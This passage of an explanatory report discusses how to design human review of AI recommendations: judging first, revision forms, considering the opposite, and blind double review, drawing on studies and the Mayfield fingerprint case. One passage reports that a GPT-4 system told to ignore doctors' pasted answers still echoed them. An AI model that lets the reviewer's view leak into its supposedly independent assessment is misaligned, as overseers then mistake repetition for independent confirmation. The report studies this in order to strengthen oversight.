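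Attachment to a first judgment may do less harm in tasks like these because people can move part of the way. Researchers often measure this movement as the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If someone first says 30%, sees advice of 70% and settles on 50%, they have moved 20 of the 40 points toward the advice, so its weight is 0.5. Pathology experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) gave AI advice an average weight of 0.51, and it influenced them more under time pressure. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) used a statistical model to estimate the weight in a forecasting experiment. The estimates ranged from 0.55 to 0.65, depending on whether the advice came from a human expert or one of two AI systems.

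An official deciding on a benefit cannot choose a verdict halfway between "qualifies" and "does not qualify", but she can change her confidence in her verdict. The form should therefore include a second confidence rating, to be filled in after she sees the recommendation. A fall from 6 to 3 shows that the recommendation made her seriously doubt her verdict, even if she keeps it.

### When the AI is better than the reviewer

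A medical trial shows a possible disadvantage of judging first when the AI is strong. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 American doctors written cases based on real patients. The doctors worked for an hour with a version of GPT-4 customised to analyse each case, compare its view with the doctor's and discuss the differences. For 27 doctors, the AI gave its analysis first. The other 43 wrote their own answers using ordinary medical references, then saw the AI's analysis and had to revise or keep them.

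Two doctors graded the answers without knowing which group they came from. They gave points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps. The mean scores were:

| | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Doctors without AI | 75% |
| Doctors, AI second | 82% |
| Doctors, AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

For the AI alone, the paper reports a mean score of 87% and a median of 89.5%, while its abstract gives 90%. The doctors' scores are means, so 87% is the figure to compare them with. It was not significantly higher than the score of either group that worked with the AI.

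Both groups did significantly better with AI than doctors did without it. The three-point difference between them was not significant, but the trial was designed to detect a difference of ten points and could easily have missed a smaller one. The AI-first group did score significantly better, by 8.9%, on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most for the patient. It was also slightly faster, averaging 631 seconds per case to the AI-second group's 688. The difference in time became significant only when the researchers left out six doctors who had not followed the instructions. All six were in the AI-second group, and leaving them out raised its average to 723 seconds.

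The 75% score for doctors "without AI" comes from the first answers of the 43 doctors who later saw the AI's analysis, not from a separate group. Some of their later improvement may therefore have come from a second look at the case, and the trial could not separate this from the effect of the AI. The researchers also did not report how the two groups did on cases where the AI was wrong. The trial therefore gives a good idea of how much judging first may lower doctors' scores when the AI is usually right, but it cannot show how many of the AI's errors judging first would help them catch.

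The study also found signs that the doctors' answers influenced the AI. Doctors in the AI-second group pasted their answers into the system along with the case, and the researchers had told the model to ignore those answers in its own assessment. In a sample of 29 cases from each group, all three of the doctor's diagnoses appeared in the AI's list in 48% of the AI-second cases, compared with 3% of the AI-first cases. For the proposed next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

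A doctor in this position could mistake the AI's agreement for independent support when the AI was partly repeating her own answer. The benefits office can prevent this by having the model produce its recommendation before the official starts, or at least without access to the official's entry. The same danger arises whenever an AI model reviews a human's decision.

### When revising pays off

Recording a judgment first protects it from the recommendation's influence, but only until the reveal. A revision rule then has to guard against the reviewer giving up the judgment too easily, as many of Agudo's participants did, or defending it too firmly, as Fogliato's radiologists seem to have done.

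The stronger reviewer from the previous section can illustrate what the rule should achieve. This reviewer disagrees with the model on 44 of 200 files and is right on 17 of them, while the model is right on the other 27. They agree on the remaining 156 files and are both right on 153 of those. The last row of the table uses invented figures for an official who checks each disagreement carefully.

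| What she does when they disagree | Correct recommendations adopted (of 27) | Own correct verdicts kept (of 17) | Correct decisions (of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never revises | 0 | 17 | 170 |
| Revises 5% of the time, whoever is right | 1 | 16 | 170 |
| Revises half the time, whoever is right | 13 or 14 | 8 or 9 | 175 |
| Always adopts the recommendation | 27 | 0 | 180 |
| Checks the evidence each time | 20 | 13 | 186 |

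Encouraging the official to revise more often raises accuracy here only because the model is more accurate than she is. If she always adopted its recommendation, she would make 180 correct decisions, but her review would be pointless because she would catch none of the model's 20 errors. To do better than that, she has to keep her own correct verdict when the model is wrong more often than she rejects a correct recommendation. In the last row, she keeps 13 such verdicts and rejects 7 correct recommendations.

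The evidence suggests that people can be somewhat selective when they revise their judgments. After Everett's doctors saw the AI's analysis, their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. The radiology residents changed 216 of their 2,230 grades after seeing the AI's output, moving 131 closer to the grade that two experts had agreed on and 80 further from it. They were also looking at the images a second time, so the AI may not account for all of the improvement. More revisions helped than hurt in both studies, which is a good reason to allow them, although more than a third of the residents' changes were for the worse.

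The office should therefore let officials revise their verdicts in every case. Forbidding revision would preserve a wrong verdict even when the recommendation pointed to a page the official had missed. Suppose that in another file she writes "qualifies" and then sees that the model has counted a savings account she overlooked on page 22. If she checks the page and finds that the savings are over the limit, she should change her verdict.

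### What the official writes

The reviewer should have to explain keeping her verdict as fully as she would explain changing it. If she has to give a reason only for changing it, keeping it becomes the easy choice, which adds to her existing attachment. She has an incentive to accept the recommendation if only rejecting it requires a reason. RisCanvi works in this second way, since an official who modifies its estimate needs another person to validate the change. This may help explain why officials modify so few estimates, though nobody has shown that it does.

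Fogliato and colleagues propose something similar for radiologists who see the AI's assessment from the start. A radiologist who disagreed with a high-confidence AI assessment of a critical finding would have to write down their reasons or get a second radiologist's opinion. This might slow down radiologists who would otherwise reject the assessment carelessly, but it doesn't make careless acceptance any harder.

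The reason should also refer to something in the file. The radiology residents had to give a reason whenever they changed a grade, but they chose it from a short list, and for 31% of the changed grades they selected "other or unclear". Another option was trust in the AI, which is not a fact about the patient. Similarly, an official who writes "the model is usually right" has not given a fact about the applicant, and she could use that reason in every file if the office accepted it.

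For the disputed savings, the second part of the form might read:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| First verdict (locked) | Qualifies, confidence 6 |
| Recommendation | Refuse: savings of 14,000 euros, limit 10,000 |
| What the disagreement is about | Whether the 6,000-euro back payment counts |
| Pages checked since the reveal | 12, 31 |
| Keep or change the verdict? | Keep |
| Reason | The letter on p. 31 identifies the 6,000 as a back payment from an earlier benefit. The rules do not count it. |
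| Confidence now (1–7) | 7 |
| Second entry locked | 10:48 |

The field for describing the disagreement matters most. To fill it in, the official has to compare the model's reasoning with her own, rather than just note that the two conclusions differ and move on. Here the comparison shows that both have the same account total and differ only over a letter. In the file with the overlooked account, it would lead her to page 22.

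As on the first form, the fields for the verdict and confidence should start empty, showing neither her first verdict nor the model's.

When her first verdict matches the recommendation, she has no disagreement to explain and can confirm the verdict. The office should not count such a file as evidence that she relied on the model. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that when a person's first judgment and the AI's advice agree, nobody can tell whether the advice influenced the final decision.

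None of these experiments tested a form that asks for page references after the reveal, so it is uncertain how well one would work. Extra steps can also backfire. In *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025), taking people through a task in several steps reduced their over-reliance on an AI but increased their under-reliance. The increase may have come from people who gave the AI's intermediate steps little thought.

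Timestamps can help the office notice when officials aren't really reconsidering their judgments. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) found that people who took longer after seeing an AI's recommendation were more likely to change their estimates and made larger changes. This doesn't prove that waiting improves decisions, since people who intend to change an answer need longer to do it. But an official who locks her second entry four seconds after seeing a recommendation that differs from hers can't have reopened the file, whether or not she changed her verdict.

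### Which verdict counts, and who sees the change

The second entry should count as the official's verdict because it reflects everything she has seen, but the first stays on record. If a second reviewer also judges the file blind, the office should compare that verdict with the official's first entry, which the recommendation could not have influenced.

The official's second entry need not settle the case. Agudo and colleagues conclude that even people who judge first are likely to be misled by AI errors, and propose that a third party make the final decision when the human and the AI disagree. The third party could be an outside auditor or a committee. An office that cannot do this for every disagreement could start with the cases in which an official changed her verdict to match the recommendation without citing anything new.

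Keeping both verdicts can make reviewers less willing to revise their judgment, and less accurate, if the people evaluating them can see both. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 freelance workers to sort images into categories. They answered first and could then switch to an AI's answer, and they knew that an evaluator's ratings would help decide who got better-paid work. When the evaluator could see only their accuracy, they switched to the AI's answer in 30.5% of cases and were right 79.1% of the time. When the evaluator could also see how often they switched, they switched in 26.2% of cases and were right 76.4% of the time.

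The workers held back even though they knew the evaluator had been told to consider only how accurate they would be in the same job. Reassuring the evaluator about the workers' good track record, and telling the workers that this had been done, did not help either. Almog found that the workers were afraid of seeming to lack confidence in their own judgment. They had some reason to be, because when workers later rated one another, they penalised three additional switches to the AI's answer slightly more than one wrong answer.

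A benefits official may likewise defend a first judgment she no longer believes if her manager can see how often she changes her verdict. The office needs the record for appeals and for checking whether its reviews work, but it can keep individual switching rates out of performance appraisals and tell officials that it does.

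## Arguing against the recommendation

Before the official locks her second entry, she writes down why the recommendation may be wrong. Psychologists have studied this technique, called "consider the opposite," since the 1980s, mostly without AI. Their experiments are good evidence that it reduces the influence of a number someone has just heard, but much weaker evidence that it helps people tell right advice from wrong, which is what a review office needs.

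### The first experiments

Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, attributed several errors of judgment to people's failure to think of possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs. One experiment examined how people interpret new evidence on the death penalty, and the other examined how they test their first impression of someone's personality. The researchers told some participants to consider the opposite, or gave them materials that made the opposite possibility easier to see. In both experiments, this corrected more bias than telling people to be as fair and unbiased as possible. A memo urging officials to keep an open mind is therefore unlikely to work as well.

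Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) tested whether the technique reduces anchoring in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*. Other researchers had already tried warning people about anchors, telling them which way the anchor would push them and offering a prize for accuracy, but none of these had helped.

An experimenter took a ten-year-old Opel with a small dent to 60 German mechanics and car dealers, all with more than five years' experience. He asked whether the car was worth repairing and mentioned that he thought it should sell for 2,800 marks or, to half of them, 5,000. Each expert first said whether that figure was too high or too low. Half then gave their own estimate. The experimenter told the other half that a friend also found the figure too high (or too low), and asked what argued against it before they gave theirs. The average estimates, in marks, were:

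| | Heard 2,800 | Heard 5,000 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no counter-arguments | 2,520 | 3,563 | 1,043 |
| Gave counter-arguments | 2,783 | 3,130 | 347 |

Counter-arguments cut the anchor's effect by two thirds, even though the experts had the car in front of them throughout. It is less clear whether the counter-arguments made the estimates more accurate. An independent expert had valued the car at 3,300 marks if sold to a dealer and 4,500 if bought from one. Arguing against the low figure moved estimates closer to that range, but arguing against the high figure moved them from inside the range to just below it.

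### Why it might work

Mussweiler and his co-authors attribute anchoring to the facts that come to mind most easily. Someone who hears 5,000 marks considers whether the car could be worth that much, and so thinks of facts that support the figure. Those facts are then the easiest to recall when the person estimates the car's value. Asking for reasons against the figure brings other facts to mind. In the housing case, an official who reads "savings above the limit" thinks about the account total. Asking her why the refusal may be wrong makes her think about money that doesn't count toward the limit.

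*Anchoring, Activation, and the Construction of Values* (Chapman and Johnson, 1999) tested this explanation. If people already think of facts that agree with the anchor, asking for more such facts should change nothing, while asking for conflicting facts should weaken the anchor's effect. In spring 1993, American students estimated the chance that US troops would be sent to the former Yugoslavia within a year. They first considered whether the chance was above or below an anchor of either 30% or 70%, and some then wrote down a reason for or against deployment.

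| Reason requested | Estimate after 30% | Estimate after 70% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.5% | 53.5% | 24 points |
| One that agreed with the anchor | 28.8% | 46.0% | 17 points |
| One that conflicted with the anchor | 35.3% | 41.5% | 6 points |

The difference between the first two rows could be due to chance, but the effect in the last row is significantly smaller than in the first. The pattern also held in an experiment with an obviously meaningless anchor, taken from the last two digits of each student's social security number.

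Another of their experiments recorded what people looked at. Twenty-four students compared a flat with a very good or very bad one, then decided how much rent they would pay for it. Students who answered a neutral question about the two flats looked at the best feature of the flat they were pricing for longer when the other flat was good (1.61 seconds) than when it was bad (1.32 seconds). Students who had to say which feature differed most looked at it for longer when the other flat was bad (2.05 seconds) than when it was good (1.32 seconds), and the comparison flat no longer had a significant effect on the rent they offered. The study was small, but it supports the hope that a counter-argument will make a reviewer go back to evidence she skipped.

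Mussweiler and his co-authors got a different result when 31 students estimated two political probabilities, including the chance that Chancellor Helmut Kohl would win the next German election. The students considered an anchor of 20% or 80%, and most of them then listed three arguments for or against the event. Listing arguments for the event raised the estimates and listing arguments against it lowered them, including when the arguments were consistent with the anchor. It did not significantly change the anchor's effect, but with about ten students in each group, the study could easily have missed such a change. If listing arguments simply moves people's judgments in the direction of those arguments, an official told to argue against a refusal will lean towards approval whether or not the refusal is right.

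Chapman and Johnson also found that anchors influenced people more if they had already listed facts about what they were judging. The official has done something similar by writing down her evidence before the reveal. She has also committed to a verdict, which may protect her in a way that notes alone may not.

### A test with public officials

In *Designing to Debias*, Nagtegaal, Tummers and colleagues (2020) studied a setting closer to that of a benefits office. They gave 1,221 British public managers and employees two invented scenarios, each containing a low or high starting figure. Participants set the maximum number of days for answering citizens' emails in one scenario and rated an employee's performance out of 100 in the other. Before answering, half of them had to give two reasons why the starting figure was too low or too high.

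| Average answer | Low starting figure | High starting figure |
|---|---|---|
| Days to reply, no reasons | 3.69 | 23.73 |
| Days to reply, two reasons | 5.20 | 19.00 |
| Rating, no reasons | 69.69 | 88.24 |
| Rating, two reasons | 71.73 | 81.56 |

Giving reasons reduced the gap between the low and high groups by about a third for reply times and by almost half for ratings. All four shifts were statistically significant, though they ranged from small to large.

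The effect also depended on who was answering and what they were judging. With the high reply time, employees adjusted their answers but managers did not, perhaps because they already viewed that figure critically or knew the legal time limits. With the low rating, the reverse happened. Nagtegaal and colleagues had not planned these comparisons and had too few people in each group to detect small effects, so an office shouldn't conclude that the technique suits one grade of staff better than another. They also note that writing down reasons may make people feel accountable, which could by itself change their answers.

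A more basic limit is that neither scenario had a correct answer, so the experiment can't show that officials' decisions improved. It shows only that two written reasons can make officials rely less on a starting figure.

### How many reasons to ask for

*When Debiasing Backfires* (Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker, 2002) found that asking for too many reasons can make a review less thorough. The paper is about hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once one knows it. In its second experiment, 79 students read about an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Most of them were told who had won, then estimated how likely they would have thought that outcome if they hadn't been told.

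| What the students did | Average estimate for the side that won |
|---|---|
| Did not learn who won (estimate for either side) | 48% |
| Learned who won | 58% |
| Learned who won, listed 2 ways the other side could have won | 54% |
| Learned who won, asked for 10 such ways | 68% |

The students asked for ten thoughts about other ways the war could have ended managed almost nine on average, yet they became more convinced that the actual outcome had been likely. They also found the task much harder. The researchers think the students took this difficulty as a sign that the war could hardly have ended differently. A later paper, *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, supports this explanation. It reports that asking for twelve thoughts about how a football game or the 2000 US presidential election might have turned out differently also backfired, except when people attributed the difficulty to their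 own lack of knowledge.

Asking for two reasons avoided the backfire, but the fall from 58% to 54% could be due to chance. Nagtegaal's team chose two after trying their scenarios on a few academics and public employees, who generally found the first two reasons easy to give and the third harder.

An official reviewing a recommendation could make the same mistake, although the example here was a war that was already over. If the form asks her for ten reasons why a refusal may be wrong and she can think of only three, she may decide that the refusal is sound.

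Sometimes the recommendation is sound. If an applicant has 40,000 euros in a single savings account and nothing in the file suggests that any of it is exempt, the official may struggle to find even one good reason against refusal, which is some evidence that refusal is right. If the form asked for ten reasons, trouble finding the tenth would show only that the form asks for too many. The office should therefore ask for one reason, leave room for a second, and accept "none found" if the official lists the pages she checked.

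### What to argue against

The official could argue against the recommendation, her own first judgment, or both. Arguing only against the recommendation is a poor choice when she already disagrees with it. She has just explained why she thinks it is wrong, and repeating her reasons may make her more attached to her first judgment.

A 1980 study by Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, which Chapman and Johnson describe, gives some support for having a reviewer argue against her own judgment. People who answered trivia questions were overconfident, and asking them why they might be wrong reduced this. Asking why they might be right made no difference.

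When the two verdicts differ, the official should therefore argue against both, so that each argument counters any influence from the other. When the verdicts match, one argument against them is enough. No experiment described here tested this rule, but it follows from the finding that arguments can sway people in either direction.

She should also write down what evidence would change her verdict, and then look for it. Otherwise a counter-argument can remain a vague worry that she either ignores or gives in to. In the housing case, these lines would come just before she chooses whether to keep or change her verdict:

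| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Best reason the recommendation may be wrong | It counts a 6,000-euro back payment that the rules exclude (p. 31). |
| Best reason my verdict may be wrong | The back payment may have gone into an account outside the 14,000-euro total. If so, all 14,000 counts. |
| What would change my verdict | No deposit of 6,000 in the accounts on p. 12 |
| What I found | P. 12 lists the deposit. |

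The second line is the most useful here. Her calculation of 8,000 euros in countable savings is correct only if the 14,000 includes the back payment, and the counter-argument prompts her to check that it does.

The step could also help when the official and the model have made the same mistake. If she had missed the letter and written "does not qualify", the recommendation would match her verdict, and neither recording a judgment first nor explaining a disagreement would reveal the error. Having to say why the refusal may be wrong could prompt her to check whether any of the savings are exempt, which would lead her to page 31.

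But such errors are rare. The stronger reviewer from the earlier example agrees with the model on 156 of 200 files, and both are wrong on only three of those. If writing counter-arguments led her to abandon just 2% of the 153 correct verdicts, she would make about three new errors, which would cancel the benefit of catching all three existing ones. This is another reason to require that she base any change of verdict on something in the file. If she remains uneasy but finds nothing, she can lower her confidence rating instead.

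### A colleague, a devil's advocate or an AI

Someone else could supply the counter-argument. If a colleague has read the file and sincerely believes the refusal is wrong, their disagreement is itself evidence against it. But the office can't produce a sincere dissenter on demand. It can only have a second person judge the file and see whether they disagree.

An assigned devil's advocate argues against every refusal, including the correct ones, so the official can't treat an objection as a sign that the refusal is wrong. She has to judge each objection on its content, and after a few weeks she may stop listening. The advantage is that every file gets an objection, even when nobody wants to contradict a manager or a trusted model.

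None of the experiments described here compared the two, but the car experiment shows why the difference matters. The experimenter asked for counter-arguments but also said that a friend disagreed with the price, so some of the experts may have changed their estimates because they took the friend's opinion seriously. In the election experiment, arguments changed the estimates without any mention of a friend who disagreed, which suggests that they have some effect on their own.

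An AI can easily write an objection for every file. But a language model can usually produce a plausible case for either side, so a well-written objection is weak evidence that anything is wrong. The AI may also miss the same things as the model that made the recommendation. If both see only account totals, for example, neither can point out the letter on page 31.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, tested AI-written arguments on people who could not easily judge the answers themselves. In a preliminary experiment, 192 online participants answered two-choice questions about law, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. All could consult GPT-3.5, and half also saw its arguments for both answers. Those who saw the arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others and 75% for the model alone. The researchers found no overall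 advantage from showing the arguments.

In the main experiment, 106 freelancers saw answers from GPT-4 and could check them online. Half also received questions from the same model to guide their research. The questions brought no overall advantage either, and after doing research both groups became more confident in the AI's answers, even when these were wrong. Both models date from 2023, and newer ones could write better arguments, but also for wrong answers. A benefits official is also better placed than these participants, because she knows the rules and has the evidence in front of her.

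If an office does use AI-written counter-arguments, each one should cite a page that the official can open. She should see them only after writing her own, because otherwise she may copy them.

### An AI that questions the reviewer's reasons

In most devil's advocate designs, an AI argues against a person's decision from its own analysis of the case. *Understanding the Effects of AI-Assisted Critical Thinking on Human-AI Decision Making* (Tian, Amin and Yin, 2026) introduces a system that starts from the person's reasons instead, and tests it on predicting whether houses had sold for a low, medium or high price.

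The participant first chooses a price category, selects the facts that support it and gives a confidence rating. The system then checks how much each fact they left out would matter:

change = P(verdict | facts cited + new fact) − P(verdict | facts cited)

Here P is the AI model's probability for the participant's verdict, given only the facts listed. Suppose someone predicts a high price because of the living area and the overall condition. The model puts the probability of a high price at 67% based on those two facts, and at 78% when the number of bedrooms is added, a change of 11 points. If a missing fact changes the probability by more than four points in either direction, the system asks how that fact would affect the person's confidence. It shows its own figure and the corresponding change in the sales data only after they answer.

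The system also looks for cited facts that weaken the person's case and facts that support a different price. It never shows the model's prediction.

The experiment had 402 participants in four groups. One group worked alone, one saw the AI's prediction with an explanation, one saw evidence for and against every price category, and one used the questioning system. Each person with AI help used it for ten houses, and the model was right about eight of them.

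People who used the questioning system gave the same answer as the model significantly less often than people who saw the prediction, both when the model was wrong (54% against 67%) and when it was right (72% against 80%). Their accuracy did not differ significantly from that of any other group, including people who worked alone. People who had either of the other two kinds of AI help were more accurate than those who worked alone.

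Over-reliance fell only among certain participants, such as those who knew more about the housing market or had a degree. That is mildly encouraging for an office whose reviewers know their field. The system was also tiring to use. Of the 102 users who gave a usable answer, 75 said they would rather have the AI's prediction, and some complained that the system gave them too much information or made them doubt themselves more.

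Users of the questioning system never saw the AI's advice, so the study did not directly test considering the opposite on that advice. It also can't separate the effect of the questions from the effect of hiding the prediction. Recchia's participants saw AI answers but did not have to write reasons against them. A direct test would need to have people argue against recommendations they can see, some of them right and some wrong.

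### More doubt or better judgment

The main objection to this step is that, like withholding the recommendation, it may make people reject more recommendations, good and bad alike. Most of the anchoring experiments don't test this, because their anchors were arbitrary. Ignoring an anchor such as the last two digits of a social security number can only help, whereas ignoring a model that is right nine times out of ten usually hurts. Mussweiler and his co-authors acknowledge that their technique can distort an accurate judgment if people use it to correct for an influence that wasn't there.

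An office can tell the two effects apart by comparing how often reviewers accept correct recommendations with how often they accept wrong ones. The first two rows below come from Tian's experiment and count any answer that matched the model's as acceptance. The other two rows are invented.

| | Right recommendations accepted | Wrong recommendations accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction shown | 80% | 67% | 13 points |
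| Questioning system | 72% | 54% | 18 points |
| More general doubt | 67% | 54% | 13 points |
| Better discrimination | 80% | 54% | 26 points |

Reviewers who become more doubtful in general accept both right and wrong recommendations less often, by a similar amount, while reviewers who get better at telling them apart accept fewer wrong ones and about as many right ones as before. Signal-detection measures separate these two effects more precisely than the gap between the two acceptance rates does. Tian's result lies between these patterns. The gap widened by five points, but the paper does not test that change, and with only two wrong predictions per person it could easily be chance.

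Even a real improvement of that size might not be worthwhile. In the earlier example of 90 right refusals and 10 wrong ones, moving from the first row to the second would mean rejecting one more wrong refusal but also about seven more right ones. That might be acceptable if a second reviewer would catch most of the mistaken approvals, but not if the official's verdict were final.

An office can run the missing test on settled files with known correct outcomes. Every reviewer would record a judgment and then see the recommendation. A third would then give their final verdict immediately, a third would first write a reason against the recommendation, and a third would first write a neutral summary of the file. The summary group controls for the effects of writing itself, which takes time and may prompt reviewers to reread the evidence. The test would support arguing against the recommendation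 if reviewers who did so accepted fewer wrong recommendations than both other groups and just as many right ones.

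## Adding a second reviewer who cannot see the first

Every step so far relies on one official. If she makes the same mistake as the model, only her own counter-argument can prevent a wrong refusal. A second official might catch the mistake if he reads the file himself instead of checking her conclusion.

In dual blind review, neither official sees the recommendation or the other's verdict until both have recorded their own. This differs from double-blind peer review, in which a journal keeps authors and reviewers from knowing each other's names. Dual blind review hides names mainly because they can hint at the recommendation or the other verdict. It is also stricter than countersigning, in which a colleague receives a finished decision with someone's name on it and signs if he sees no problem.

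### The Mayfield case

In March 2004, the FBI's laboratory examined a fingerprint from a bag of detonators found near the site of train bombings in Madrid that had killed almost 200 people. An examiner matched it to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. A second examiner verified the match, their unit chief agreed, and the FBI arrested Mayfield in May. A court-appointed expert agreed too. Then the Spanish police identified an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud, as the source, and Mayfield went free after 14 days in custody.

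The verifier knew the first examiner's conclusion from the start, because the laboratory verified only matches. The only record verifiers made of their work was a signature. In about three years and thousands of identifications, the unit chief had never had to settle a disagreement between an examiner and a verifier, which suggests that verification rarely stopped an identification.

Seven outside experts who reviewed the case for the FBI called the later examinations "tainted" by knowledge of the first. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General (2006), in *Office of the Inspector General's Assessment of the Causes*, was less sure, because it found no sign that the verifier had been hasty and because the court's expert, who had no FBI colleagues to please, made the same mistake. But that expert wasn't blind either, and he later described the point at which his mind "shifted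 toward agreement with the Bureau's identification." The unit chief admitted that his regard for the two examiners had biased his own review.

The Inspector General attributed much of the error to the similarity of the two men's prints. As many as ten details on Mayfield's finger resembled details on Daoud's. This was partly because a computer search had suggested Mayfield, and searching millions of people's prints finds the closest non-matches as well as the true match. The first examiner also charted 15 matching details, five of which did not exist on Daoud's finger. He had probably read those five into the blurred print after seeing Mayfield's. A blind verifier comparing the same two prints could have made the same mistake. The case shows that the old verification step offered little protection, but it doesn't prove that blinding would have prevented the error.

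### What the FBI changed

The FBI has since introduced blind verification, according to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011). A supervisor chooses a verifier from a different team, who is less likely to have overheard anything about the case. The verifier receives one unmarked photograph of the crime-scene print. He also receives photographs of the known prints instead of images from the search screen, which would reveal that the computer had proposed a match.

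Stopping the request itself from revealing the first examiner's conclusion was harder. In *Office of the Inspector General's Assessment of the FBI Laboratory's Responses*, the Inspector General had recommended including non-matching decoys in a small share of all verifications, with someone other than the first examiner choosing them. The FBI found decoys difficult and slow to make, so it settled on a simpler method. Blind verifiers now receive cases in which an examiner matched only one print, excluded only one, or found only one inconclusive. Examiners told the Inspector General that they could not guess the earlier conclusion from the package.

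The FBI also now requires each examiner to finish analysing the crime-scene print, and document the analysis, before looking at any suspect's print. If she notices a new detail during the comparison, she marks it on a separate photograph so that the original analysis stays intact.

Forensic researchers call this approach linear sequential unmasking. *Biased and Biasing* explains that even information an examiner needs can bias her, so she should examine the evidence before she sees the suspect's material. An expanded version applies to other kinds of expert work. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* gives the example of a handwriting expert who studies the disputed document before seeing the suspect's handwriting. *Operation makalu air crash*, which discusses the identification of disaster victims, lists three criteria for ordering information: how strongly it may bias the examiner, how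 objective it is and how relevant it is.

A benefits office could order its files the same way, with bank statements and official letters first, then the applicant's own explanations, then earlier caseworkers' opinions.

### Masking in a review office

The second official needs the same protection from the model's recommendation as the first, and he also needs protection from her.

| Hidden from the second official | What it could tell him | How to hide it |
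|---|---|---|
| Recommendation, score and summary | The model's answer | Block access until his entry locks |
| First verdict and confidence | His colleague's answer | Show only that an entry exists |
| First official's name | Whether contradicting her would be awkward | Assign files through a supervisor or the software |
| Her notes and page references | Which evidence she found decisive | Give him a clean copy of the file |
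| Reason for choosing the file | That someone refused or disputed it | Mix in files with other outcomes |

The first reviewer's name matters because people defer to status. A field study of European firearms examiners, *Cognitive biases in the peer review of bullet and cartridge case comparison*, found that the odds of disagreement were about five times as high when the second examiner did not know the first one's conclusion. If examiners who knew the conclusion disagreed in 2% of cases (an invented figure), blind examiners would disagree in about 9%. Scurich and Albright (2026), in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, add that the difference was larger when the first examiner had the higher professional status. The field study used real casework in which nobody knew the right answers, so it can't show whether the extra disagreements corrected errors.

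Scurich and Albright nevertheless want laboratories to abandon verification that isn't blind, because it gives the impression that two people reached a conclusion independently. They cite an examiner who wrongly matched bullets in a 2023 test. The colleague who verified the match already knew the examiner's conclusion and agreed without further discussion.

Knowing why a file was chosen can sway a second reviewer as much as knowing the first reviewer's verdict. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, participants compared a criminal's face with three possible matches, all of them innocent. They more often picked the person who had supposedly committed similar crimes before, although the researchers had assigned that history at random. A file marked "possible fraud" could affect an official in the same way.

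Neither official should control the blinding. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) describes English screening software that replaces the first reader's opinion with the word "Entered" when blinding is on. But the first reader decides whether to turn it on, and the second can change the setting during the session. In a benefits office, a supervisor or the software should control this setting, and the log should show whether the second official saw the first's decision before recording their own.

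Masking ends when both entries have locked, so strictly the first official should wait until then to see the recommendation. In practice, she can see it as soon as her own entry locks, because nothing she learns later can change that entry. She must not discuss the file with her colleague until he has finished.

### How often both are wrong

If each official gives a wrong verdict on 20% of files, it is tempting to multiply the two rates and conclude that both will be wrong on only 4%. That is correct only if their errors are unrelated. The general formula is:

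P(both wrong) = e₁e₂ + r√(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂))

Here e₁ and e₂ are the two error rates, and r is the error correlation, the degree to which the officials go wrong on the same files. When r is 0, the second term disappears. When r is 0.3, it adds 0.3 × 0.16, or 4.8 percentage points, and both officials are wrong on 8.8% of files. For 100 files with two possible verdicts, the results are:

| Error correlation | Both wrong | One wrong | Both right | Share of agreed verdicts that are wrong |
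|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 32 | 64 | 5.9% |
| 0.3 | 8.8 | 22.4 | 68.8 | 11.3% |
| 0.6 | 13.6 | 12.8 | 73.6 | 15.6% |
| 1 | 20 | 0 | 80 | 20% |

When both are wrong, they agree, and nothing alerts the office. In the bottom row, the second official adds nothing at all.

The table also shows why managers should not treat a high rate of agreement as a sign of quality. The officials agree on 68 files when their errors are unrelated and on about 87 when the correlation is 0.6, but they share more than three times as many errors in the second case. If the second official copies the first one's verdicts, the correlation moves towards 1. Blinding the second official prevents copying but does not remove the other causes of correlated errors.

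Two reviewers who cannot see each other's work can still make the same mistake if they had the same training. If the same instructor told both officials that every euro in an account counts, both will refuse the applicant even after reading the letter carefully. Written guidance that leaves out the exemption for back payments would have the same effect. The file can also mislead them both, for example if the scan of page 31 is too faint to read. In the Mayfield case, examiners were similarly misled by the resemblance between two men's fingerprints.

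Even without a shared mistake of this kind, the two officials' errors will be correlated if some files are harder than others. Suppose each official errs on 5% of the easy files and 35% of the hard ones, and half the files are hard. Each then errs on 20% of files overall. If their errors are unrelated within each half, both will be wrong on 6.25% of files, a correlation of 0.14.

Fingerprint research gives an idea of how strongly errors cluster on particular cases. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (2012), Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues retested 72 examiners after about seven months, without telling them that they had seen the prints before. The examiners had originally ruled out a true match in 8.8% of comparisons, and they repeated 30% of those errors on the retest. By the formula, that is a correlation of roughly 0.23 between an examiner's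 errors on the two tests. Two different examiners would presumably share fewer errors, though Ulery and colleagues also found that different examiners often missed the same true matches.

By contrast, no two examiners made the same false match, and none of the four false matches in the retests recurred. This is encouraging for blind verification, but false matches were so rare that there was little chance of seeing one twice.

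An office can lower the correlation by choosing a second official who trained elsewhere or works in another team. If the file would mislead anyone, the office can do little except obtain better evidence.

### Double reading in breast screening

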